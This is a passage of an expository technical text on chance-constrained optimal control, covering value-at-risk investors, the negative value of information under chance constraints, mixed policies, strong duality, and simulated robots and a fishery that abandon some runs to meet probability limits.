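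In Basak and Shapiro's model of a whole market, investors with value-at-risk limits make share prices more volatile in falling markets and less volatile in rising ones. Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg, in *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices*, built on that model and found that such investors tend to reduce volatility, though with undesirable effects in some cases. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) added sudden price jumps and found that these push the investor towards full insurance, which makes the problem of larger losses less severe. These results are all theoretical. Basak and Shapiro suggest that their model could explain the heavy losses of some banks and hedge funds in August 1998, but this assumes that those firms were managing their portfolios to value-at-risk limits.

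### When free information makes the planner worse off

Decision theorists raised a different objection in the 1970s. A planner under a chance constraint can end up worse off by receiving free information before making a choice. This can't happen to someone who maximises expected utility, because they can always ignore the information.

Schmidt, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) give a simple case in *Climate targets under uncertainty*. A planner has to keep global warming below a threshold, say 2 °C, with a probability of at least 0.5. Climate sensitivity, which measures how strongly temperature responds to greenhouse gases, is 2, 3 or 4 °C with equal probability. Light emission cuts are enough only if the sensitivity is 2 °C, moderate cuts if it is 2 or 3 °C, and deep cuts in all three cases. The paper does not specify the costs of these cuts, so we assume they are 1, 2 and 9.

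| Sensitivity | Planner never learns it | Planner learns it, 50% required after the news | Planner learns it, 50% required overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | moderate cuts, 2, safe | light cuts, 1, safe | light cuts, 1, safe |
| 3 °C | moderate cuts, 2, safe | moderate cuts, 2, safe | moderate cuts, 2, safe |
| 4 °C | moderate cuts, 2, unsafe | deep cuts, 9, safe | no cuts, 0, unsafe |
| Average cost | 2 | 4 | 1 |
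| Probability of safety | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |

If the planner never learns the sensitivity, moderate cuts meet the requirement at a cost of 2. If the planner learns it first and the 50% requirement still applies afterwards, the planner must make deep cuts on learning that it is 4 °C, and the average cost doubles to 4. By the planner's own measure, free and perfect information therefore has a value of −2. Its value is still negative if the planner may randomise, because the lowest achievable cost is then 1.5 without the information and 2 with it.

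The requirement can even become impossible to meet. If no policy could stay below the threshold at a sensitivity of 4 °C, moderate cuts would still satisfy the limit before the sensitivity was known, but no policy would satisfy it once the sensitivity was found to be 4 °C.

In *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (1974), Blau published an example in which sample information had a negative value and perfect information had an even lower one. Charnes and Cooper disputed his analysis in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma* (1975). Hogan, Morris and Thompson went further than Blau in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (1981), calling chance-constrained programming "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". They compared it with models in which the planner can take corrective action, at a cost, once the outcome is known. In their *Response* (1983), Charnes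 and Cooper replied that the critics had contrived a very simple example to indict all chance constraints and had analysed it incorrectly.

Jagannathan, in *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models* (1985), tried to reconcile the two sides by introducing a utility function. LaValle (1987) replied that this produces a different problem from the chance-constrained one, so its good behaviour doesn't refute Blau. Nau, in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* (1987), reviewed this exchange and added a numerical example of how hard it is to explain the value of information under a chance constraint. Schmidt, Lorenz and colleagues side with the critics and credit LaValle with rigorously confirming the criticism in 1986. The arithmetic of the climate example is easy to check, so the value of information clearly can be negative. It is still open to argument whether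 a sensible planner would hold the requirement fixed after each piece of news.

### Where the conflict with expected utility lies

Expected utility rests partly on the independence axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Under this axiom, a preference between two options shouldn't change when both are mixed with the same third option in the same proportion.

Suppose the planner knows that the sensitivity is 4 °C. Doing nothing is certain to exceed the threshold, so the limit rules it out and the planner has to choose deep cuts at a cost of 9. Now suppose instead that the sensitivity is 4 °C with probability 1/3 and lower with probability 2/3, and that in the lower cases the planner stays below the threshold at an average cost of 1.5. Both options at 4 °C now meet the 50% requirement. The overall average cost is 1 with doing nothing and 4 with deep cuts, so the planner now prefers doing nothing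 at 4 °C. Under expected utility, the comparison at 4 °C wouldn't depend on the outcomes in the other cases.

Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, argued that anyone who violates independence will turn down information in some situation. Schlee, in *The value of perfect information in nonlinear utility theory* (1991), qualified this by showing that perfect information never has negative value for someone who satisfies a weak dominance axiom. Dominance principles generally require that a plan whose outcome is at least as good in every case also be at least as good overall. The climate planner also violates this requirement. For each sensitivity, the planner would never choose the outcome without learning over the one with learning, but still ranks the plan without learning first because its average cost is 2 rather than 4.

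A fixed penalty avoids the conflict. Suppose the planner has no limit and instead incurs a penalty of λ = 10 for an unsafe outcome. The planner then makes the choices in the table's first two policy columns, moderate cuts without the information and the matching cuts with it. The cost plus expected penalty is 2 + 10/3 = 5.33 without the information and 4 with it, so the information is now worth 1.33. Under the limit too, the extra cost raised the probability of safety from 2/3 to 1, but a chance constraint assigns no value to safety above the required level.

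Schmidt, Lorenz and colleagues recommend such a price, under the name cost-risk analysis. But the planner may then violate the target deliberately again. At λ = 5, the planner still chooses moderate cuts without the information, but does nothing after news of 4 °C, because paying 5 is better than spending 9. Neubersch, Held and Otto (2014), in *Operationalizing climate targets under learning*, describe this as sacrificing the climate. They suggest setting the price so that, without learning, the planner just meets the official target. In the small example, this rule wouldn't determine whether the planner gives up after bad news, since any λ between 3 and 21 leads to moderate cuts without learning, and the planner gives up whenever λ is below 9.

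Their main remedy is to penalize every degree and every year above the threshold, instead of applying a single penalty for crossing it. A planner who can no longer stay below 2 °C then still has a reason to prefer 2.1 °C to 4 °C. This remedy closely resembles Basak and Shapiro's limit on expected loss. Neubersch and colleagues used a climate-economy model whose target was a 66% chance of staying below 2 °C. They found that learning the climate sensitivity in 2015 instead of 2075 was worth between 0.15% and 0.66% of consumption every year.

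The table's last column avoids negative values differently, by applying the requirement to the total probability before the news arrives. The planner can still ignore the news, so hearing it can't do any harm. However, the lowest-cost plan is to make no cuts at 4 °C, because things would have gone well at 2 or 3 °C. Schmidt, Lorenz and colleagues call this a questionable recommendation. It is the same time inconsistency that arises for a vehicle in a storm.

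### From investors and planners to robots

Basak and Shapiro's exact result depends heavily on complete markets. Their investor can choose wealth in each state separately and move money between states at known prices, and so can stop protecting wealth in exactly the states where protection is most expensive. A robot can't trade battery charge in one gust of wind for safety in another, and each of its actions affects all its later positions.

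The finding about larger losses also depends on a fixed budget. A robot can become safer by accepting a higher average operating cost, without taking anything away from the runs it abandons. The limit stops mattering after the first violation, so there is no general reason to expect the robot to cause more damage after that point than a robot with no limit.

The investor's case looks milder than the robot's because the investor is risk-averse. Basak and Shapiro assume that marginal utility grows without bound as wealth approaches zero, so the investor keeps some wealth even in the worst states. The standard control problem has no such term, so unless the severity of a crash affects battery use, brushing against an obstacle scores the same as hitting it at full speed.

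The investor also has to meet the limit on only one date. A portfolio can fall below the floor in March and recover by December, so gambling near the boundary can succeed. A robot can't undo a violation. Basak and Shapiro write that the best plan keeps its structure when the limit applies repeatedly over time, but they provide the details only on request.

A joint chance constraint set at the start of a run limits the total probability of failure, so an extra sensor can't make the optimal policy worse. Information can have negative value only if the controller replans with the same α after each reading. In the weather example at α = 0.90, observing the weather is worth 1.62 units a trip, but only because it lets the vehicle concentrate its permitted failures in storms.

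## Computing the optimum with a price on safety and mixed policies

The weather and climate examples have few enough options to list them all and pick the best. This is impossible even for a small robot problem. On a grid of 121 positions with 12 actions and 15 steps, there are 12¹⁸¹⁵ policies that never randomise, a number with 1,959 digits. Putting a price on safety lets one run a series of ordinary backward calculations instead of listing every policy. But this method is only guaranteed to find the exact optimum if the controller may choose between policies at random, and a designer may have good reasons not to allow that.

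### Every policy as a point on a graph

We can plot any policy as a point (C, V), where C is its expected operating cost and V is its probability of a safe run. Schmid and colleagues call the set of all these points the performance set. Its Pareto front consists of the points where the cost can't be lowered without losing safety. The problem is to find the lowest-cost point with V at or above α.

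*Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Ono, El Chamie and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which a driver can take path A, which costs 20 on average and fails 0.5% of the time, or path B, which costs 10 and fails 1.5% of the time. The limit on failure is 1%. If the driver has to settle on one path, only A qualifies. But a driver who tosses a fair coin to choose between them has an expected cost of 15 and a 1% chance of failure, which meets the limit.

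The coin toss is a mixed policy, which means the controller picks one policy at random from a set before the run starts and follows it to the end.

Randomising helps here even though the weather and the road don't adapt to what the driver does. In rock-paper-scissors, a player randomises so that the opponent can't exploit a pattern, and gains nothing from it if the opponent never adapts. Ono and colleagues explain that randomising helps in this case because the limit works against the objective, as if two players shared one controller. Without the limit, the driver would always take B.

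### Why two policies are enough

If the controller follows policy 1 with probability η and policy 2 otherwise, then

C = ηC₁ + (1 − η)C₂

V = ηV₁ + (1 − η)V₂

As η goes from 0 to 1, this point moves along the straight line between the two policies' points. With more policies in the draw, the controller can reach every point in the convex hull of the performance set, which is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the set. Schmid and colleagues prove that mixed policies reach exactly this region. Any draw gives a weighted average of points in the set, and any point in the hull is such an average.

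They also claim that a draw between two policies can reach any point in the hull, which is slightly too strong. If there were only three policies, at the corners of a triangle, reaching a point in the middle would require all three. This doesn't affect the optimum, which lies on the edge of the hull because the controller could lower the cost at the same safety from any point inside. Two policies are enough to reach any point on the edge. The same reasoning supports the general rule in Ono and colleagues that a problem with K limits needs a draw between at most K + 1 policies.

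A controller could instead randomise during the run, perhaps using the full history so far. Schmid and colleagues rely on an older theorem that mixed policies can match any such policy, so restricting the controller to a single random draw before the run doesn't raise the minimum cost.

### Which policies a price can find

For a given λ, the backward recursion minimises C − λV. Points with the same value of C − λV lie on a straight line whose slope is set by λ. Lowering this value moves the line towards lower cost and greater safety, and the best policy is the last point the line touches. Varying λ can therefore find only policies that a straight line can touch from outside.

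To see what it misses, we can add a middle path with a cost of 18 and a 1% risk to the driver's options. The last three columns show operating cost plus λ times the risk.

| Path | Operating cost | Risk | Total at λ = 300 | Total at λ = 1,000 | Total at λ = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0.5% | 21.5 | 25 | 30 |
| Middle | 18 | 1.0% | 21 | 28 | 38 |
| B | 10 | 1.5% | 14.5 | 25 | 40 |

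If the driver can't choose between paths by coin flip, the middle path is the best one that meets the limit. However, it isn't optimal for any λ, because it beats A only when λ is below 400 and beats B only when λ is above 1,600. If a designer gradually raised the penalty for failure, the driver would switch from B, which is too risky, straight to A, which costs more than necessary.

For each λ, the lowest value of C + λ(α − V) over all policies is also a lower bound on the operating cost of meeting the limit. A policy that meets the limit has V ≥ α, so the second term is zero or negative, and the policy's operating cost C can't be below that value. The dual problem is to find the λ that gives the highest bound. In the driver's case, this is λ = 1,000, which gives a bound of 25 − 1,000 × 0.01 = 15.

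The coin-toss policy also has a cost of 15, so the optimum equals the best bound, a property called strong duality. If the driver may not toss a coin, the optimum is 18 while the best bound is still 15, which leaves a duality gap of 3. Ono and colleagues prove that the saving from mixing always equals the duality gap without mixing.

Strong duality holds for mixed policies because a convex hull has no dents, so some straight line touches it at the optimum. The proof also requires a finite λ at which the best policy is safe enough. The Pareto front of deterministic policies, which never randomise, may have dents, and the middle path lies in one. If the front curves outward everywhere, a single deterministic policy is already optimal and mixing doesn't improve on it.

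Planners that commit to a fixed list of actions, without reacting to what happens, choose from a smaller set of policies. Schmid and colleagues suggest that this set may well be non-convex, and that mixing several lists could close the resulting gap.

### Strong duality for limits on averages

Limits on expected violation have strong duality for a closely related reason. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros, 2024) describes a policy by its occupancy measure, which lists how often the system is in each state and takes each action there, with later steps given less weight because the runs never end. The expected total operating cost is the sum of each entry multiplied by the operating cost of that state and action. The expected total violation is calculated the same way, so the objective and the limit are both linear in the occupancy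 measure.

The lists that policies can produce form a convex shape with flat sides, so the problem is a linear program. A linear program with a finite optimum has no duality gap. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain et al., 2019) reaches the same conclusion.

The same argument covers a whole-run limit once the state includes the memory bit, so strong duality holds for both kinds of limit on a finite grid.

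Finding the right λ does not by itself give a policy. At λ = 1,000, paths A and B tie, and a solver might return either one, although A costs too much and B breaks the limit. Grontas and colleagues note that recovering a policy from the multipliers is generally no easier than solving the original problem. Many learning algorithms that adjust λ during training have guarantees only for the average of all the policies found along the way, and simply averaging the parameters of several neural networks does not produce that average. Drawing one saved policy at random before each run would give the right average, but it requires storing all of them.

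### Finding λ by repeated halving

With a single limit, recovering the policy is easy, because the search for λ also produces the two policies to mix. Schmid and colleagues use bisection:

1. Compute the safest policy and the lowest-cost policy, and continue only if α lies between their safety levels.
2. Start with a range for λ from 0 to (C of the safest policy − C of the lowest-cost policy) / (V of the safest policy − α).
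3. Run the backward recursion once with λ at the midpoint of the range, and compute the safety of the resulting policy.
4. If its safety is at or below α, make the midpoint the new lower end of the range. Otherwise make it the new upper end.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the error bound is small enough, then mix the policies found at the two ends.

The starting range is wide enough because, at its upper end, a policy that falls short of α loses at least as much in safety credit as it could save in operating cost. The test in step 4 works because a higher λ never makes the best policy less safe.

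Write V₁ for the safety of the policy at the lower end and V₂ for the safety of the policy at the upper end. The controller draws the safer policy with probability

p = (α − V₁) / (V₂ − V₁)

which brings the overall safety to exactly α. The cost of this mixed policy exceeds the optimum by at most

p(1 − p) × (width of the λ range) × (V₂ − V₁).

Since p(1 − p) is at most 1/4 and V₂ − V₁ is at most 1, the error is at most a quarter of the width of the range, and this bound halves with every step.

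In the weather example with α = 0.95, the safest policy has a cost of 3.8 and is always safe, while the lowest-cost policy has a cost of 1 and always fails. The upper end therefore starts at (3.8 − 1) / (1 − 0.95) = 56.

| Step | λ tried | Best policy at that λ | Probability of safety | New range for λ | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | always acts safely | 1.00 | 0 to 28 | 1.33 |
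| 2 | 14 | fails in every storm | 0.90 | 14 to 28 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 21 | always acts safely | 1.00 | 14 to 21 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 17.5 | fails in every storm | 0.90 | 17.5 to 21 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 19.25 | always acts safely | 1.00 | 17.5 to 19.25 | 0.04 |

After step 2, the policies at the two ends are already the right ones, and mixing them equally gives the optimal cost of 2.85. The remaining steps only tighten the guarantee, and it takes 21 steps to bring the bound below one millionth. In a robot simulation with α = 0.6, Schmid and colleagues reached the same precision in 20 steps.

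Ono and colleagues treat the search as a root-finding problem, since the gap between the policy's safety and the required level changes sign at the right λ. Standard methods such as Brent's can then converge faster than repeatedly halving the interval. With several limits, λ has one value for each limit, and finding these values requires more general optimisation methods.

### An exact answer from two linear programs

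Bisection may approach the exact λ without ever reaching it. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2024) replaces the search with two linear programs, which solve a finite problem exactly in a finite number of calculations.

The first program treats λ and the value J of every state at every step as unknowns. In place of the minimum over actions in the backward recursion, it has one inequality for each action u:

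Jₖ(x, b) ≤ ℓₖ(x, u) + E[Jₖ₊₁(x′, b′)]

At the last step, J may not exceed the final operating cost plus λ(α − 1) for a successful run, or plus λα for a failed one. Values of J that satisfy all these inequalities cannot exceed the true values at that λ. Maximising J at the starting state therefore makes it equal to the true value there, and because λ is also a variable, the program finds the λ that gives the highest bound.

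That maximisation counts only the starting state, so J can be too low at other states, and a policy based on it could choose bad actions. The second program keeps λ fixed and gives every state some weight, which raises all the values to their true level. Several actions may then tie, and the ties can be broken to give either the safest policy or the lowest-cost one. If the lowest-cost policy isn't safe enough, the controller mixes the two using the same formula for p.

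In one example, a robot must reach a target area with a probability of at least 0.6. The floor size, number of steps and operating cost are the same as for the delivery robot. This is a reachability problem with no forbidden areas, so the robot can fail only by not arriving. The memory variable records whether it has arrived. Schmid and colleagues divided the floor into 11 × 11 positions, allowed three speeds and four headings, and estimated the effect of each action from 400 simulated moves.

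| Policy | Operating cost | Runs that reach the target |
|---|---|---|
| Safest of all | 24.87 | 88.24% |
| Safest of those that tie at the right λ | 13.57 | 64.04% |
| Cheapest of those that tie at the right λ | 10.45 | 51.72% |
| Cheapest of all | 0.00 | 0.32% |
| Mixed policy, on the grid | 12.55 | 60.00% |
| Mixed policy, on the continuous floor | 12.11 | 55.81% |

The weight on the safer tied policy is (60 − 51.72) / (64.04 − 51.72), or about 0.67. The expected cost is then 0.67 × 13.57 + 0.33 × 10.45, or 12.55 with unrounded weights. The safer policy costs 3.12 units more and its success rate is 12.32 percentage points higher, so the price λ is 3.12 / 0.1232, or about 25.

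The last row comes from 10,000 simulated runs in which the robot could be anywhere on the floor, not just at grid points. The success rate fell to 55.81%, so the policy broke the limit. Sampling error can't explain this, since it is only about half a percentage point with 10,000 runs. Schmid and colleagues attribute the drop to the grid, which only approximates how the robot really moves. The same thing happened in their other two examples, where success fell from 90% to 86.35% and from 25% to 23.40%.

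Strong duality can't prevent this, because it makes the answer exact only for the model on the grid. A designer could use a finer grid, or ask for a higher α than the task needs and check the result by simulation. But computing time grows quickly as the grid gets finer. This problem took 391 seconds on a desktop processor. With 11 points for each coordinate, a drone described by three positions and three velocities would have about 1.8 million states.

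Accepting slightly less than the highest possible safety can greatly reduce the cost. In the 90% example, where the robot has to stay out of forbidden areas for the whole run, the safest policy succeeds in 94.70% of runs on the grid at a cost of 11.87, while the optimal policy succeeds in 90% at a cost of 3.63.

### Tossing the coin before the run or at every step

In the weather example, the averages are the same whether the vehicle tosses its coin in the morning or waits until a storm arrives, but in longer runs the timing can matter a great deal.

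*Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach—Avoid Problems* (Omidi, Begum and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a start, a goal and a danger state. The aim is to maximise the probability of reaching the goal while limiting the probability of reaching danger, over an unlimited number of steps. In the start state, the controller can wait or go. If it goes, it stays there with probability 0.9. When it moves, it ends up in danger with probability β and at the goal otherwise, and remains in that state forever. Let β be 0.2 and the limit on the probability of danger be 0.16.

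A stationary policy uses the same action probabilities every time it is in a given state. If it goes with any positive probability, it will eventually leave the start and end up in danger 20% of the time, which breaks the limit. The only stationary policy that meets the limit waits forever and never reaches the goal. A controller that randomly chooses once, at the start, between always going (probability 0.8) and always waiting (probability 0.2) ends up in danger in 16% of runs and reaches the goal in 64%. With β = 0.01 and a limit of 0.99%, a controller of this kind reaches the goal in 98% of runs, while the stationary policy that meets the limit still never reaches it.

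The controller must either remember the draw or keep track of time. Omidi and colleagues point out that a policy whose probabilities depend on the time can produce the same results. In the example with β = 0.2, a controller still at the start would go with probability 80% at first, 58% after 10 steps, 33% after 20 and 2% after 50. This problem doesn't arise in the linear programs of Schmid and colleagues, because their runs have a fixed length and their policies may depend on the step.

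For the general case, Omidi and colleagues use one linear program to build what they call a lottery policy. The controller starts with one stationary policy and switches permanently to another at a random moment during the run. In an example with six states and a required safety of 85%, the lottery policy meets the limit exactly and reaches the goal in 53.7% of runs. A stationary policy built from the same solution by Ávila and Junca's method is 95.7% safe but reaches the goal in only 38.3% of runs.

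Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) propose randomising at every step in *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. They also use a different limit, which requires that from every safe state, the next T steps be safe with at least a set probability. They prove that an optimal policy under this limit needs at most two possible actions in each state, and can choose between them by flipping a coin whose bias depends on the state. The proof again uses a convex hull, this time for each state separately, with each action as a point.

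Like a separate limit for storms, this would stop the vehicle from giving up in every storm. But the permitted risk resets at every step, so a run much longer than T steps can accumulate more risk than the limit appears to allow.

In a simulation, Shen and colleagues steered a point past danger zones to a goal, with violations in 17% of runs. The best deterministic policy took a detour and earned a mean reward of 0.87. The flipping-based policy sometimes took the risky direct path through the middle, otherwise took a more cautious detour to compensate, and earned 1.83. Its advantage disappeared once the limit allowed about 22% violations, because a deterministic policy could then take the direct path too.

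Their practical method trains several policies at different limits with an existing algorithm, then uses a small linear program to pick two and find the weights for mixing them. The weights come from averaging the results of whole policies, as if the controller drew one policy per run, but the published procedure draws again at every step, which is not equivalent in general. If one policy passes an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, a robot that keeps switching between them could drive into it. Still, in tests on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning, the method raised the reward at the same average violation where the trade-off curve had a dent and made no difference elsewhere, which matches the theory.

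### When a single run gets the riskier policy

In the example from Ono and colleagues, the driver knows which path to take once the coin has landed. If it is path B, the driver is supposed to set off even though the risk is 1.5%, which is above the limit. The limit holds on average over both paths, but half of all runs follow a path that breaks it. The formulation does not restrict how unsafe the worse policy may be. In the one-step example with a required safety of 0.25, half of the runs use a policy that is certain to fail.

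Mathematically, the guarantee holds even for a single run, which has a 99% chance of success before the coin toss. A defender could therefore say that the objection misreads the guarantee, since a probability limit always averages over things nobody knows yet, such as gusts of wind. But the coin differs from the wind because the operator tosses it, sees the result and can ignore it. Ono and colleagues list planning future Mars landings among their test problems. Operators who drew the riskier landing plan would have a chance of success below the agreed threshold and a safer plan already computed, so it's hard to imagine them going ahead.

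They could instead always use the safer of the two policies, which meets the limit without a coin flip. This raises the operating cost from 12.55 to 13.57, or 8%, for the robot that has to reach a target, and from 15 to 20, or a third, for the driver. The safer of the two is not always the best deterministic policy, since the driver could take the middle path at 18. But no value of λ leads to that path, so finding it takes a different and usually harder search.

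The gap between the two policies is often small. In the examples from Schmid and colleagues, it is 12 percentage points when the robot has to reach the target, one point when it also has to avoid obstacles, and zero when it only has to stay out of forbidden areas.

In a finite problem, a designer can also shrink the gap without raising the expected cost. At the right λ, the two policies differ only in decisions where the actions tie. If the designer changes these decisions one at a time, turning the riskier policy into the safer one, every policy along the way is still optimal at that λ. Somewhere in this sequence the safety crosses α, and the policies just before and after the crossing differ only in the decision at one position and time step. Mixing those two meets the limit at the same minimum cost, and most runs may never reach the point where they differ. But if a robot does get there,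 the coin flip may still determine whether it is almost certain to stay safe or almost certain to fail, as with the vehicle in a storm.

Moving the coin toss into the run doesn't answer the objection, because the overall probabilities stay the same and some runs still take the riskier action. The only difference is that the operators can't tell beforehand which ones will. If they want every run to start with a policy that meets α by itself, they have to give up mixing and accept that there may be no λ that yields the best remaining policy.

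## What simulated controllers do under these limits

In 2023, Schmid and colleagues computed optimal policies for larger and noisier tasks than that of the vehicle in the storm, and these policies still broke the limit deliberately. The vehicle has only two actions, so its behaviour alone might have just reflected a lack of options. In a larger task, a controller could perhaps have saved operating cost by taking many small risks instead of abandoning whole runs.

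Each policy was calculated on a grid from a known model of the system, with no learning, so insufficient training can't explain the violations.

### A penalty for every unsafe step

Ono and colleagues replace the whole-run limit with a limit on the average number of unsafe steps. Their controller therefore receives a penalty of λ at every unsafe step, whereas the exact method applies the penalty only at the first.

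This substitution made little difference in their own tests. They computed policies for a robot on a 100 × 100 map with five obstacles and a run of 50 steps. With a 10% limit on the risk of failure, the robot failed in 8.05% of 10,000 simulated runs. With limits of 1% and 0.1%, it failed in 0.81% and 0.06% of runs, respectively. Counting unsafe steps explains only part of the gap between the failure rates and the limits. At the 10% limit, the robot averaged 0.087 unsafe steps per run, below the 0.1 allowed, partly because the method returns a single policy instead of mixing two.

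Schmid and colleagues compared the two methods at limits that allow much more risk. Their vehicle moves at a constant speed of 3 on a 50 × 50 floor and chooses only its direction, while random pushes almost as large as its own movement throw it off course. The operating cost of each step is the squared distance from the centre of the floor, so the vehicle should get to the centre and stay there. However, part of the floor is forbidden. For comparison, a vehicle that could stay at its starting point would have a total operating cost of about 7,100.

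Both methods produced policies with 90% safety. The average operating cost was 7,580 with the per-step penalty and 7,260 with the exact method, about 4% less. With the per-step penalty, a vehicle that enters the forbidden area leaves as fast as it can, because each further step there adds another λ. With the exact method, only the first violation counts, so after it the vehicle keeps crossing the area whenever that minimizes operating cost.

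If safe runs have about the same operating cost under both policies, the whole difference of 320 comes from the unsafe tenth of runs, each of which would have an operating cost about 3,200 units lower. The size of the difference is uncertain because the averages come from 150 runs per policy, only about 15 of them unsafe, and the paper reports no spread. The ranking is more certain because the exact method finds the lowest expected operating cost that any policy on the grid can achieve at that level of safety.

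On another map, the forbidden area covers the middle of the floor, where the operating cost is lowest. At α = 0.6, the exact policy had a cost of 4,122, and Ono and colleagues' method had a cost of 5,822, or 41% more. At α = 0.1, the costs were 1,522 and 4,113. To explain this second gap, Schmid and colleagues kept the per-step penalty but measured the true probability of a safe run, which lowered the cost from 4,113 to 3,330. Overestimating the risk therefore accounts for about 800 of the extra 2,600 units, and the per-step penalty accounts for the other 1,800.

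The per-step penalty can even favour the less safe of two policies. In an example with three steps, one policy has a 10% chance of entering the forbidden area at the first step and staying there to the end, so it averages 0.3 unsafe steps. Another has a 20% chance of entering at the last step, so it averages 0.2. If their operating costs are equal, the per-step method picks the second policy at every positive λ, although that policy is twice as likely to enter the forbidden area. Raising the penalty therefore can't always make the controller as safe as possible.

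The per-step penalty still suits some tasks. If harm grows with time spent in the forbidden area, as it would with overheating or radiation, a designer should want the vehicle to leave quickly, and 320 units is a modest loss in exchange. The exact method is better only if a run with one unsafe step is as bad as a run with twenty.

### A fishery that can't recover

Schmid and colleagues also simulated a fishery. The waters can hold 40 units of fish. At each of 100 time steps, about a fifth of the stock dies naturally, a random number of young fish join it, and the controller chooses how hard to fish. Few young fish survive when the stock is small. In trial runs, a stock below 13 units almost never recovered, even if fishing stopped. The goal is to catch as much as possible while keeping at least a 75% chance that the stock stays above 13 units throughout.

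Ono and colleagues' full method finds no policy that meets this limit. The method would accept only policies that average at most 0.25 unsafe steps per run, and a collapse lasts until the end of the run. If the stock collapsed in just 1% of runs, always halfway through, the average would already be 0.5. For the comparison, Schmid and colleagues therefore kept the per-step penalty but adjusted λ until the true probability of a safe run was 75%.

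| Penalty for collapse | Total catch | When fishing is most aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Once per run | 130.13 | Early, and whenever the stock is already in danger |
| At every unsafe step | 121.69 | Towards the end |

Changing the penalty changes when the controller chooses to violate the limit, but does not eliminate the violations. Under the exact method, the controller loses λ once, whether the stock collapses at step 20 or step 100. When the stock is unlikely to survive to the end, catching whatever remains therefore adds little to the controller's expected loss. Under the per-step penalty, a collapse at step 20 leads to about 80 penalties, while a collapse at the last step leads to only one. The controller therefore protects the stock for most of the run, then chooses to collapse it just before the end.

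The crash at the end happens partly because the objective gives no value to fish left in the water after step 100. A designer could fix that by adding a reward for the remaining stock. The reward would do less to stop the exact policy from fishing out a stock in trouble, because a stock that will probably collapse anyway adds little to the expected reward.

### Robots that stay at the start

Ono and colleagues came across a mild form of giving up when they set up their path-planning test. Their robot receives a penalty of 1 if it doesn't end exactly on the goal, plus a small penalty for each unit of distance it travels. They set the distance penalty at 0.00001, noting that it must be very small because otherwise the best policy is to stay at the start for the whole run. Their reported averages imply that the robot ends exactly on the goal in only about 11% of runs, so the trip of roughly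 85 units would stop being worthwhile if the distance penalty rose to somewhat above 0.001.

Reducing the penalty for movement works there because the penalty for failing to arrive is fixed. It doesn't work for the delivery robot, whose limit covers both collisions and failed deliveries. If the designer divides all operating costs by ten, the search for λ produces a value one-tenth as large, and the optimal policy stays the same.

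In 2026, Schmid and colleagues computed this robot's optimal policy for four floor plans, with α = 0.6, and simulated each policy 1,000 times. On the plan called "Simple", the average operating cost was 16.38 for safe runs and 0.96 for unsafe runs. Since operating cost is the sum of the robot's speeds, a robot with a total of 0.96 has hardly moved. In most of the unsafe runs, the robot stays near the start and never attempts the delivery. In a few, it may have failed on the way. For example, the average would also be 0.96 if one unsafe run in ten had an operating cost of 9.6 and the others had zero.

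The robots that do set out take a long, cautious route, even though the policy is allowed to fail 40% of the time. Staying at the start has no cost, so it is a better way to use the permitted failures than taking a risky route. Suppose a cautious route costs 16 units and succeeds 96% of the time, while a risky one costs 13 and succeeds 65% of the time. To succeed in 60% of all runs, the robot has to attempt the cautious route in 62.5% of runs, at an average cost of 10 across all runs, or the risky route in about 92% of runs, at an average cost of 12.

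The simulations fit this explanation. As Schmid and colleagues raised the required safety on a floor with a slit through the obstacle, the average cost over all runs rose linearly, while the cost of a safe run stayed the same. A stricter limit only reduced the number of robots that stayed at the start. Relaxing the limit therefore reduces the number of deliveries without lowering the cost of each one.

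A policy can also mix runs that pursue the goal with runs that abandon it when the limit is on average violation rather than on whole runs. Grontas and colleagues simulated an agent crossing a 25 × 25 grid with 45 obstacles, and set limits on collisions and path length that no policy could meet together. Their algorithm returns the policy that comes closest to meeting both. With a tight limit on path length, this policy seemed to choose at random between a route to the destination that wasn't safe enough and wandering around an obstacle-free part of the grid. The agent thus gives up on arriving in some runs to stay safe on average.

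### How safe-optimal control removes the reward for giving up

Schmid and colleagues' remedy, safe-optimal control, leaves failed runs out of the average operating cost. It gives each run a weight a between 0 and 1, which the optimisation chooses together with the policy:

minimise E[a × operating cost of the run]

subject to E[a × (1 if the run is safe, 0 if not)] ≥ α.

If every weight is 1, this is the standard problem. A run with weight 0 counts towards neither the average operating cost nor the limit. An unsafe run contributes nothing to the limit, so the best choice is to give it weight 0. The original limit still holds because no weight exceeds 1, so the true probability of a safe run is at least α.

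With a multiplier λ on the safety limit, the quantity to minimise is the average of a × (operating cost − λ) over safe runs. The best weight a is 1 if a safe run's operating cost is below λ and 0 if it is above. (One formula in the paper puts the cut-off at λ(1 − α), but it is λ in the problem the algorithm solves.) A safe run is therefore worth λ minus its operating cost, or zero if that is negative, and an unsafe run is worth zero regardless of its battery use.

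This changes what the controller must remember. In the standard problem, the battery already used is gone whatever the robot does next, so the backward calculation can ignore it. In safe-optimal control, a failure cancels that cost, so the robot needs to know how much it has used to work out what it would lose by failing. Schmid and colleagues add this running total, c, to the state. They also add one final decision after the last step, where the controller chooses whether the run counts. The calculation is then

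W₁₅(x, c) = the lower of c − λ and 0 if the run is safe, and 0 if it is not

Wₖ(x, c) = minimum over actions u of E[Wₖ₊₁(x′, c + ℓ(x, u))]

where x includes the record of whether the run has already failed. The second line has no separate term for the operating cost of the step, because it goes into c. The rest of the method is the same as before, with bisection to find λ and mixing to meet the limit exactly.

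Remembering the running total makes the problem much larger. The total can reach 45 units, which gives 225 levels in steps of 0.2. With 50 × 50 positions, the grid has 562,500 states instead of 2,500. The computation took between 80 and 110 seconds for each value of λ.

### Why expensive safe runs must also be droppable

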